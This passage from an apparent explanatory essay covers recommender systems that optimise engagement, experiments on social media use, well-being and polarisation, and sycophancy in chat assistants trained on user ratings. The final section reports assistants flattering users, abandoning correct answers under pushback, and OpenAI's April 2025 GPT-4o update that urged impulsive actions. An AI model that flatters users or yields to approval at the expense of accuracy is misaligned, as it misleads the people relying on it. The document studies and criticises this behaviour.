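The company might also go further. If it raised moreishness to about 0.91, the average session would reach 15 items and her benefit would fall to zero. Above that level she would stop coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the content with the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit. The company would see use climb steadily and then collapse. This fits the familiar users who spend hours a day on a site and then announce that they are deleting their accounts.

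The argument from subscriptions is also weaker in this model. A subscriber stays as long as the service is worth its fee, so the fee sets the minimum value she must get from it. If that minimum is just under 1, she will keep paying for the quarrels, and the company won't learn from her staying that it could have given her 9. A rival offering the lessons could win her over only if she can tell how much better off she would be. Still, a subscription business has less reason than an advertising business to prefer the longer session, because the extra eight items earn it nothing.

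### When engagement is a good guide

Use and benefit can diverge even without moreishness, because content can take longer to give people what they came for. Suppose nobody is impulsive, so p is 0. A short repair video with a value of 6 and a span of 0.5 gives an average session of two items and a benefit of 10. A padded series with a value of 2 and a span of 0.8 gives an average session of five items and a benefit of 5. The user deliberately watches every episode because each is still worth more than her alternative, but she would have been better off with the short video.

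Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the content people use most isn't the content that benefits them most, it must either be more moreish or have both a longer span and a lower value.

So engagement is a reasonable guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such a collection to salad. Their theorem limits how much the user can lose when the most-used content is chosen. If moreishness never exceeds 0.1, all values lie within 0.1 of 3, and the user would consume five items on average of the content that is best for her, she loses at most about 1.3 units of a benefit of around 10.

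Most collections are probably mixed, because items that are hard to put down are often also more enjoyable. Suppose instead that value on the cookery site rises with moreishness, so that v = 3 + 0.8p. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, the user's benefit rises from 10 to 11 and the average session grows from five items to six. After that the benefit falls, reaching zero when the average session is nearly 19 items long. An engineer who tested only the first small increase in moreishness would see longer sessions and happier users, and might reasonably conclude that the two rise together.

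That conclusion can mislead even a well-meaning platform. Its tests measure how long people stay, but people may stay longer because the lessons are better or because the quarrels are more addictive. A third party's browser plug-in that reordered the feed for the user's own good would have the same problem if it relied only on her activity.

### Telling chips from salad

A company can learn more by asking a few users how they feel after sessions of different lengths. In the model, longer sessions always go with greater benefit for the cookery lessons, where span exceeds moreishness and value is more than twice W. For the quarrels, benefit rises with session length, then falls. With the figures above, the best sessions last nine items and bring a benefit of about 3.7, while a session of 30 items leaves the user almost 6 units worse off than if she had stayed away. A small survey could reveal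 that turning point, and the company could then use its much larger records of behaviour more cautiously.

It can also count visits, because average session length alone is not enough to detect rising moreishness. A possible sign is that sessions get longer while fewer people open the app.

If many users leave right after a suggested break, that is another sign that they had been staying out of impulse. The break gives the reflective side of a user who has had enough a chance to stop, but it makes little difference to someone who still wants to watch.

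Even offering more choice can harm users. Suppose each thumbnail on a page has a 20% chance of setting off an impulsive click. The chance that at least one does is 49% with three thumbnails and 89% with ten. More thumbnails also give the user's reflective side better options, so the best number lies in between. In the examples Kleinberg and colleagues calculated, a platform seeking long sessions tended to offer more choices than was best for the user, though they also found a case where it offered fewer.

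### What else the user might be doing

If click data mislead, a company often can't solve the problem by simply recommending what is good for people. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) explain why in *Recommendation and Temptation*. One of them once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, from Netflix's DVD service, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

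Their model gives every item two scores for each user: enrichment, which is what she really gets from it, and temptation, which is its immediate pull. She chooses whichever option, on or off the platform, has the highest weighted mix of the two. They want to maximise the enrichment of what she does, including off the platform, which may differ greatly from the enrichment of what the system recommends.

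In a hypothetical case, temptation counts for three-quarters of a user's choice and enrichment for one-quarter. On Saturday her alternative is online gambling, which has an enrichment of 0 and a temptation of 7, so its choice score is 5.25. On Sunday her alternative is revising for an exam, which has an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 3, so its score is 4.5.

| The platform recommends | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | What she gets on Saturday | What she gets on Sunday |
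|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A demanding documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 0, because she gambles | 9, because she revises |
| A popular science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 2 | 2 |

On Saturday the best recommendation for her is the science show, because it is worth watching and tempting enough that she will choose it over gambling. On Sunday the best recommendation is a documentary that she will ignore. A system that ranks by predicted choice would show her cat videos on both days. Adding the cat videos to a page that already offered the science show would also make her worse off, since she would pick them instead.

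Some companies already think about such alternatives. Luis von Ahn, who created the language app Duolingo, has spoken of making learning as addictive as social media because his lessons compete with the other apps on a phone. Reed Hastings, as chief executive of Netflix, counted sleep among his company's competitors. A company that wants to leave its users better off should sometimes prefer that they sleep instead of using its service.

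Anwar and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items. It produced more enrichment than four simpler methods, even when the software had to estimate people's preferences from records. But when the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives, ordinary engagement ranking, which uses predicted clicks, did better than ranking by users' ratings because it kept people away from those less enriching alternatives.

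The researchers also tested the method on real film ratings from the site MovieLens, but they had to simulate the clicks, and they assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings. These tests show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes. The method also suits Netflix or YouTube, where people choose what to watch, better than a feed of short posts, which people read almost as soon as they see them.

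### The effort of teaching a system

Users can also try to train a recommender by refusing what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead they must plan for this to be worthwhile. In one example, a listener wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. She decides reflectively whether to press play, but impulsively how long to listen. If she plays the singer's songs, she listens for longer, so a system that rewards listening time will offer more of them.

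Suppose that calm music is worth 10 to her each time and the singer is worth 8. To teach the system, she has to turn the singer down, which gives her nothing that time, and then she gets calm music from the next time on. Over five rounds, accepting the singer brings 5 × 8 = 40, and refusing once brings 0 + 4 × 10 = 40. Refusing therefore pays only if she looks more than five rounds ahead. In general,

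rounds she must look ahead > value of preferred item / (value of preferred item − value of tempting item)

If the singer were worth 9, the user would have to look more than ten rounds ahead. The lesson takes longest to benefit her when the tempting item is nearly as good as the one she prefers. A user who does not look that far ahead keeps accepting the singer, and in Shirali's terms the algorithm has aligned her to its own objective.

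This burden falls on people whose tastes are unusual for the platform. The formula applies when so many other users prefer the tempting item that the system offers it by default. If enough people want calm music, as she does, and would refuse the alternative, the system has reason to offer calm music from the start.

A button that signals disinterest can reduce the burden, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. In the example, if she listens to the singer twice as long as to calm music and pressing the button takes 1 unit of effort, she needs to look only 3.5 rounds ahead instead of five. She no longer has to refuse the singer every time to signal her preference. But the button helps less as the tempting item becomes more absorbing. If she listened to the singer four times as long as to calm music, she would need to look 4.5 rounds ahead.

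Shirali assumes that users know how much each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows their strategies. Real users have to work out what they want and how the system will react, so the burden may well be heavier in practice. The Netflix engineer observed that settings and controls often fail because nobody uses them. Most people spend only a tiny part of their day on each app, and they don't want to use that time to improve their future recommendations.

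### The objection from paternalism

A company that ranks by considered preference has to decide that a person would be better off with something she would not pick. Critics can fairly ask what qualifies it to do so. Its staff may mistake their own tastes for their customers' considered preferences, and someone who watches crime shows after a long shift may be content with that choice on reflection. The model of the two decision-makers cannot reveal such a mistake, because it assumes that the reflective preferences are the real ones. The model does not treat every impulse as harmful, though, and Kleinberg and colleagues think a sensible host would still put out some chips.

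Anwar and colleagues compare their approach to libertarian paternalism, the idea that institutions may steer people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise, proposed by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler. They say their system imposes no moral standard of its own and only uncovers wishes that temptation had hidden. They also deny that ranking by clicks is neutral, because a platform that ranks this way has chosen to serve the self that gives in to temptation. They suggest letting users choose between the two kinds of ranking when they join, and predict that users would always choose the enriching one, because the self with long-term goals makes that choice.

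That prediction follows from their model, but real people may click through a sign-up page as impulsively as they click on anything else. If they do, most will end up with the company's default ranking, and any default favors one of the two selves over the other.

The reply about neutrality is convincing, but it doesn't show that a company can tell what people would want on reflection. Mistakes may also be harder to correct in a system that ranks by enrichment. If a system that ranks by clicks wrongly predicts that someone likes opera, she ignores the opera and the system learns from that. A system that ranks by enrichment might treat her indifference as proof that opera is good for her but not tempting enough. Correcting that mistake would take a rating or survey response from her, and according to the Netflix engineer, only a small fraction of customers rate anything.

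## What experiments on users have found, 2018–2026

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a party guest keeps eating chips she no longer wants, and her host cannot tell from the empty bowl that she had stopped wanting them. The model does not measure how many people use real products this way, or for how much of the day. To find out, researchers have paid people to stay off social media, offered them tools to limit their use, asked them about individual posts and changed the order of their feeds.

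### Time Well Spent's survey

Early critics of the industry relied on a survey. Williams and Harris founded the Time Well Spent campaign, which teamed up with Moment, an iPhone app that records how long people spend in other apps. According to Nautilus' *Modern Media Is a DoS Attack on Your Free Will* (2017), they asked 200,000 people to rate their most-used apps after showing them how much time they had spent in each. Heavier use of an app generally went with lower satisfaction. The Internet Health Report put happy use of Facebook at 18 minutes a day and unhappy use at 47.

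It is unclear how many people answered. Quartz's *23 minutes is the right amount of time to spend on Facebook* reported that Moment asked users a yes-or-no question about whether they were happy with their time on an app, and that about 13,600 had responded in three months. Thrive Global's *The apps that make us happiest* counted about 20,000 people who gave ratings, or 4% of half a million users. People who install an app to track their screen time may already be worried about it, and those who rate their apps may be more worried still.

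Even a full set of answers could not show that the apps made anyone unhappy. Someone who has just learned that she spent an hour on Facebook may regret the hour because the number looks large. Unhappiness may also lead to app use, since lonely or bored people may use their phones more.

Suppose people's answers mostly reflect their mood. Anna starts the evening at 8 on a ten-point scale, spends 20 minutes on an app and ends at 8.2. Ben, who is lonely, starts at 4, spends 50 minutes and ends at 4.5. The app helped both, and it helped Ben more, but a survey taken afterwards would show that the heavier user was less happy.

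A randomised experiment avoids this problem because researchers choose at random who uses the app less. In a large enough trial, the two groups start out about equally lonely, so any later difference between them probably comes from the change in use.

### Four weeks without Facebook

In the autumn of 2018, during the first year of Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" ranking, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American users through Facebook advertisements. They asked how much money each would want for deactivating their account for four weeks, until just after the midterm elections. About 61% would accept less than $102. The economists randomly assigned these people either to deactivate for payment or to carry on as usual (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020).

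The people who left Facebook for four weeks spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with friends and family. They knew less about the news, but their political views were less polarised, and they reported somewhat higher well-being. Afterwards, they used Facebook much less than the comparison group. They were also willing to give it up for less money.

The drop in later use is the most direct evidence on whether people had been using Facebook more than they wished. They may have learned what life was like without it and chosen to use it less. Or they may have simply lost the habit, which need not mean that their judgment had improved. The trial left out people who wanted $102 or more to leave Facebook, who presumably valued it most. Participants also knew whether they had left, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

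### Limits that people set for themselves

Two of the same economists then looked for a more direct measure of unwanted use. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) look back on an experiment they ran in 2020 and published in full in 2022. The 1,933 participants, American adults also recruited through Facebook, installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. The researchers tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

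At the start, more than half of the participants thought they used their phones too much. About 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth, while 42% wanted no change. Most felt that their phones made their lives better, but 19% felt that they made their lives worse.

Economists divide addiction into habit formation, in which use today increases use tomorrow, and a self-control problem, in which people plan to cut down and then fail to. Allcott and colleagues designed a separate treatment to measure each.

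To measure habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. That would have earned them about $2.33 a day, so they can't have valued most of that time very highly. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day (about 8%) less than the comparison group.

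To measure self-control, the researchers gave another randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Limits took effect the next day, and an app closed when its time ran out. Using the tool was optional and unpaid, but 89% of the group used it. The group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks.

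This result is a problem for the view that behaviour reveals what people want, because a person content with her phone use would have no reason to pay for limits on it. The objection from paternalism also has less force here, because the participants chose the limits themselves.

Allcott and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate that people would use these apps 31% less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. Unlike the 16% fall, which was measured, this estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how people choose and form habits. Both figures are averages across very different people. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

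The estimate may be too low in some respects. It rises when the researchers reweight their sample to match the American population. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song also reported in the original paper that people give little thought to how habits form and are partly unaware of their own self-control problems. People who don't notice a problem will not pay much to solve it. On the other hand, the surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched the use they said they wanted. A company that only added such a tool to a settings menu would probably see a smaller effect.

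The experiment measured overuse but did not vary what any feed showed, so it cannot separate the effect of ranking from the effects of notifications, boredom or the phone itself. One of the six "apps" was the web browser. The experiment also took place at the beginning of the pandemic, before short videos had spread across most platforms. Allcott and colleagues think these videos may have changed the kind and amount of addictive use.

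People can overuse a product and still benefit from it overall. The researchers estimate that self-control problems cost each user about $4.62 every three weeks, or $80 a year. Across 254 million American users, this comes to about $20.3 billion a year. They also cite estimates that a single platform benefits its American users by between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. If both figures are roughly right, the benefits exceed the cost of overuse.

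### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

Estimates of what a platform is worth usually come from asking people how much they would have to be paid to quit while everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, argue that this can overstate the benefit. Someone who leaves alone misses what her friends are doing on the app, a loss she would not have if the app did not exist.

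They tested this in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students, asking about TikTok in July and Instagram in August and September. Students named the lowest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks. They knew that the researchers might later make them a random offer, which would take effect only if it met their price. This gave them a reason to answer honestly, because a student who would accept $40 but asked for $60 would miss out on an offer of $50.

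The researchers also asked how much students would want to be paid, or would pay, for all participating students at their university to deactivate together. The researchers said they would carry out the deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of the university's students. The figures below are for current users.

| Four weeks of deactivation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
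| Average payment wanted to leave after the researchers ask the others to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for all participants to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for this | 60% | 46% |

The first and third rows imply a price for being left out. By the researchers' definitions,

value of using the app while others use it − value of not using it while others use it = $55

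value of using the app while others use it − value of a campus without it = −$24

Subtracting the first line from the second gives −$79. On average, then, a TikTok user would consider being the only one without the app for four weeks $79 worse than four weeks in which nobody had it. For Instagram the figure is $53. This is why a student might sensibly use an app every day and also pay to get rid of it for everyone. The app could trap her in this way even if she were neither impulsive nor mistaken and its feed ranked posts exactly as she wished.

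*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, reports users' own reasons for staying on platforms they wished did not exist. Among these users, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason. The researchers also asked about map apps, to check whether students simply disliked technology companies or other people's phone use. Only 5% would have preferred a world without them.

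The size of the trap is less certain than its existence. When the researchers asked TikTok users, 33% said they would rather live in a world without the app, although 60% had been willing to pay for a joint deactivation. Among Instagram users, 57% preferred a world without the app and 46% had been willing to pay. The questions differ, since a month without TikTok on one campus is a smaller change than a world without it, but the gaps are large enough to make any single percentage doubtful.

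The sample may also over-represent people who want to leave, because only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Participants thought there was about a 45% chance that the joint Instagram deactivation would happen. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less, which suggests that doubt about the plan did not produce the result.

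### Whether Twitter's ranking gave users what they asked for

Milli and colleagues tested ranking itself, which none of these experiments did, in a February 2023 audit of Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They recruited 806 American users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which list each came from.

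Among other questions, the researchers asked users whether, when they used Twitter, they wanted to see tweets like the one shown. The results are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely ratings vary. In a bell-shaped spread, about two-thirds of ratings fall within one standard deviation of the average. Across all tweets, users rated the engagement ranking's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest tweets. For political tweets, they rated the ranking's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. If the ranking made no difference, chance would produce gaps at least this large about 2% and 0.5% of the time, respectively.

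The result therefore partly supports both sides. By users' own account, ranking by engagement did not make the timeline as a whole worse, and may have made it very slightly better. But Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline, and many people might expect that to come with a much larger gain in stated preference. On politics, what users said they preferred differed from what they engaged with.

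The ranking also made the tweets people saw angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 for political tweets. Expressions of hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies rose by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading the tweets the ranking had picked, readers felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. The researchers had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, sad and anxious. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

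The team then built a third timeline from the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not, and kept the ten highest. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. However, almost all the improvement came from dropping tweets by the user's political opponents and tweets that attacked her own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

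Someone who hears only from allies because she asked to may not be getting what she would want on reflection. There is some evidence that a timeline can serve both preferences. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those without hostility, the timeline contained much less hostile material and did not show people more tweets from their own side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected by engagement ranking, whereas a platform has far more.

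People who read and rate twenty tweets in a survey may respond differently from people who scroll past them. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Twitter's earlier recommendations had probably affected whom people chose to follow, and therefore which tweets appeared in the list of newest tweets.

### Replacing the ranked feed during the 2020 election

Angry posts can briefly worsen a reader's mood without changing her politics. Academics working with Meta tested for longer effects in the last months of 2020. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some consenting users a feed that showed the newest posts first and left the others with the usual ranking. The sample was 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's school of public affairs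 (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. After three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, in how far apart people stood on issues or in affective polarisation (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one).

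Related experiments in the same project reduced posts from like-minded sources and removed reshared posts. Neither change detectably affected political attitudes. Tom Cunningham calculated in the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* that changing Facebook's ranking for about six weeks altered affective polarisation by less than 0.03 standard deviations in each of three experiments.

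Cunningham does not think this settles the larger question, because polarisation across the United States has grown by 1.1 standard deviations. Suppose a feed adds 0.01 standard deviations every six weeks, which is within the range the trials allow. If the effect never faded, it would add up to almost 0.9 standard deviations in ten years. A trial of a few months cannot exclude such a slow effect, but nobody has shown that these effects accumulate, and Cunningham sees other reasons to doubt that social media has contributed much.

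A trial that changes individual users' feeds also leaves the rest of the platform unchanged. If engagement ranking had led Polish parties to publish more attacks, as one party's staff told Facebook, users with a chronological feed would still have seen those attacks, so comparing them with users of the ranked feed would miss this effect.

The study's timing led to another dispute. Around the November election, Meta introduced temporary measures to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected in *Science* in 2024 that these measures had reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, the study's point of comparison. Readers might therefore conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protected people from misinformation better than a chronological feed, when the ranking with the temporary measures had done so.

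This objection is strong against any general claim about untrustworthy content but weaker against the finding on attitudes, which held for several outcomes on two platforms. An unusually restrained ranking could still have hidden an effect on attitudes. At most, the study shows that three months without Meta's late-2020 ranking did not noticeably change the politics of adults who had already used it for years.

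### Newer experiments on X

In an experiment on X during the 2024 presidential campaign, Piccardi and colleagues changed one element of the feed and left the rest of the ranking alone. They explain in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) that earlier attempts had given mixed results. For example, showing people more from the other party had reduced polarisation in one experiment and increased it in another. They suspected that hostility mattered, not which party a post came from.

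Researchers built software that used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chat assistants, to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and to move them up or down as the page loaded. In a ten-day trial with 1,256 participants, people who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt cooler by a similar amount.

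Together with the Twitter audit, this result makes it plausible that engagement ranking shows people more hostility and that the hostility makes them like their opponents less. But no single experiment has tested both steps together. Piccardi and colleagues chose how far to move the posts, and an ordinary ranking change might alter people's exposure less. The two-point shift was also small, and ten days is too short to show whether it would last.

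Switching a ranked feed on may have a different effect from switching it off. Germain Gauthier and colleagues ran a seven-week trial with about 5,000 American users of X in 2023 and published the results in *Nature* in 2026. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged and shifted towards conservative positions on some issues, such as the war in Ukraine. People who moved in the other direction did not shift back. Neither change had a significant effect on affective polarisation.

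The researchers found that the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after it was turned off, which probably explains the asymmetry. If the same thing happens elsewhere, turning off a ranking for three months is a poor test of its effects in earlier years, and the 2020 Facebook result is less reassuring. The finding concerns X in 2023 and depends on what its ranking favoured at the time. It also doesn't support Russell's claim that feeds learn to change people, since the shift may have been a side effect.

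### Well-being and mental health

In the deactivation studies, people who used social media less usually felt a little better. The figures below, all from Allcott and colleagues, are changes in an overall index of well-being.

| Experiment | Reduction in use | Change in well-being, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Four weeks off the site | +0.09 |
| Facebook or Instagram, published in 2025 | Five additional weeks off one platform | About +0.05 |
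| Six types of app, 2020, with payments | 56 minutes a day | +0.09 |
| Six types of app, 2020, with limits | 22 minutes a day | +0.04, not clearly different from zero |

If well-being follows a bell-shaped curve, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile, and 0.05 to about the 52nd. Allcott and colleagues put the larger gain at 25% to 40% of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help and group training, which is respectable but modest for a change that costs nothing. In their own experiment, the gain came mostly from better concentration and less distraction. They found no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

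The average effect can be small even when the effect on a minority of users is large. If one user in ten gained half a standard deviation and the others gained nothing, the average gain would be 0.05 standard deviations. These experiments may also understate the effect of everyone cutting down together. The participants left while their friends stayed, so the harm of missing out reduced any benefit. Bursztyn and colleagues found this harm to be considerable among students.

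The public argument is mostly about teenagers. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others have pointed out that adolescents' mental health worsened as smartphones and social media spread, and argued that these technologies caused the decline. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* in 2024 that the research does not support such a strong claim, and that young people who already have mental-health problems may use these platforms more, or differently. The same difficulty affected Moment's survey. Trends over time are just as hard to interpret, because many other things in teenagers' lives changed in the same years.

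Some of the better evidence for harm comes from before the modern feed. In a 2022 study, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used Facebook's spread across American colleges between 2004 and 2006 to compare colleges that got access early with those that got it later. Students' mental health worsened after the site arrived. The timing did not depend on whether students were already becoming unhappy, so this is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation between use and mood. But Facebook did not yet rank posts by engagement, so the harm, if it was real, must have come from something else, such as students comparing themselves with one another, and a better ranking formula might not remove it.

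The experiments on adults cannot settle the argument about teenagers. In the 2020 study of limits, participants under 30 responded much as older ones did, but the average age of this younger group was 24. To test Haidt's view properly, researchers would need to follow whole schools or friendship groups of teenagers who gave up social media together for much longer than five weeks.

### How strong the evidence is

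The evidence for excess use is the strongest because it compares what people did with what they had said they wanted. Many adults use social media more than they would choose in advance, a minority of them by more than an hour and a half a day. In the best measurement, from a sample recruited through Facebook in 2020, letting people limit themselves reduced use by about 16%. The estimate of 31% depends on a model. No one has measured how much of this excess comes from engagement ranking.

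Users are also dissatisfied, but more selectively. Their ratings of political tweets show dissatisfaction, as does students' wish that TikTok or Instagram would disappear from their campus, but most people in the 2020 study thought their phones improved their lives. Users who object to angry political posts may like the rest of their feed, and students who resent having to use Instagram may have no complaint about how it ranks posts.

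The experiments leave little doubt that ranking changes which political posts people see, but its effect on what they believe is less certain. Meta's ranking had no detectable effect on political opinions over three months in 2020, while X's ranking changed some opinions in seven weeks in 2023, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim about how algorithms affect political beliefs. The evidence that feeds have caused widespread mental illness is weaker still. Short trials in adults suggest that using social media less improves well-being slightly on average, but they cannot show whether social media seriously harms some teenagers.

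## Chat assistants trained on user approval, 2023–2026

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT writes a new answer for each user, whereas a feed chooses among posts that other people have written. The assistant's makers train it partly on what people think of its answers. Opinions given seconds after reading an answer are still a proxy, even though asking for them, instead of guessing them from clicks, looks like the remedy that critics of engagement wanted. Assistants trained on such opinions tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

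### How approval becomes an objective

Developers begin with a base model, a program trained on a huge collection of text to predict what comes next. It can continue a passage, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant. The model usually learns first to imitate examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Workers then read pairs of answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. A second program, called a reward model (or preference model), learns from these comparisons to predict people's choices, so it can score new answers. The assistant then answers many requests, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

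Some companies also use ratings from ordinary users, who can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer.

Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she is about to leave her job and put her savings of £20,000 into a café, and asks what it thinks. The assistant could praise her courage and tell her to trust her instincts. Or it could point out that rent and wages of £4,000 a month would use up her savings in five months if few customers came, and suggest that she try a market stall first. She has already told her friends about the café, so she would give the first answer a thumbs-up and the second a thumbs-down. Those ratings would stay the same even if the café later failed.

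### Early evidence of sycophancy

A team at Anthropic, which makes Claude, looked for this effect in five assistants already on the market from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). The assistants praised a poem, argument or piece of mathematics more when users said they liked it or had written it. When the researchers replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27%.

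To find out whether human ratings encouraged this, the team took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They had another model label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which agreed more with the user. They then fitted a formula that predicts the preferred answer:

probability that people prefer answer A = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here s is the total weight of the features on which A is ahead, minus the total weight of those on which B is ahead. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more popular. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

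A small bias of this kind can still have a large effect on what an assistant does. Suppose agreement has a weight of 0.24 and truthfulness a weight of 0.20, and the café owner's two answers differ in nothing else. Then s is 0.04, and people prefer the flattering answer only 51% of the time, but a program that always picked the higher-scoring answer would flatter her every time. Real training doesn't go that far, and many other features also affect the score.

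Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It rated a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained the error, the model usually rated it above the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it rated the false answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each false answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

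The evidence that ratings were the main cause of sycophancy is weaker. Some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with the preference model, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began. In another test, the researchers used the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, and two of the three forms they measured became less common.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traced sycophancy through 13 publicly available versions of models, saved at different stages of training. Base models seldom dropped an answer because the user objected, but every post-trained version did. When the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Post-training includes imitation as well as ratings, so this doesn't show that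 ratings alone cause the behaviour. Yao and colleagues also found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin.

Researchers disagree about the term "sycophancy". Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that it traditionally means calculated insincerity for personal gain, which presupposes human motives. They also criticize studies of sycophancy for not examining how people perceive the answers. The narrower definition used here avoids the first problem because it describes what an assistant does without attributing a motive. But someone still has to judge when an assistant has agreed with a user instead of giving good advice.

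### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. It began withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

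OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and an added reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

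Some invented scores show how that could happen. Suppose the main signal gives the frank answer about the café 6 points and the flattering answer 4, while the users' signal gives the frank answer 5 and the flattering answer 9.

| Weight on users' ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 4 + 3.6 = 7.6 |
| 0.6 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 4 + 5.4 = 9.4 |

The order flips when the weight passes 0.5, just as changing how much a comment counts can reverse the order of two posts in a feed.

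OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Results on its standard tests of skills and behaviour were generally good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about changes in its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. Managers chose to rely on the favourable figures over the testers' impressions, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

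The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

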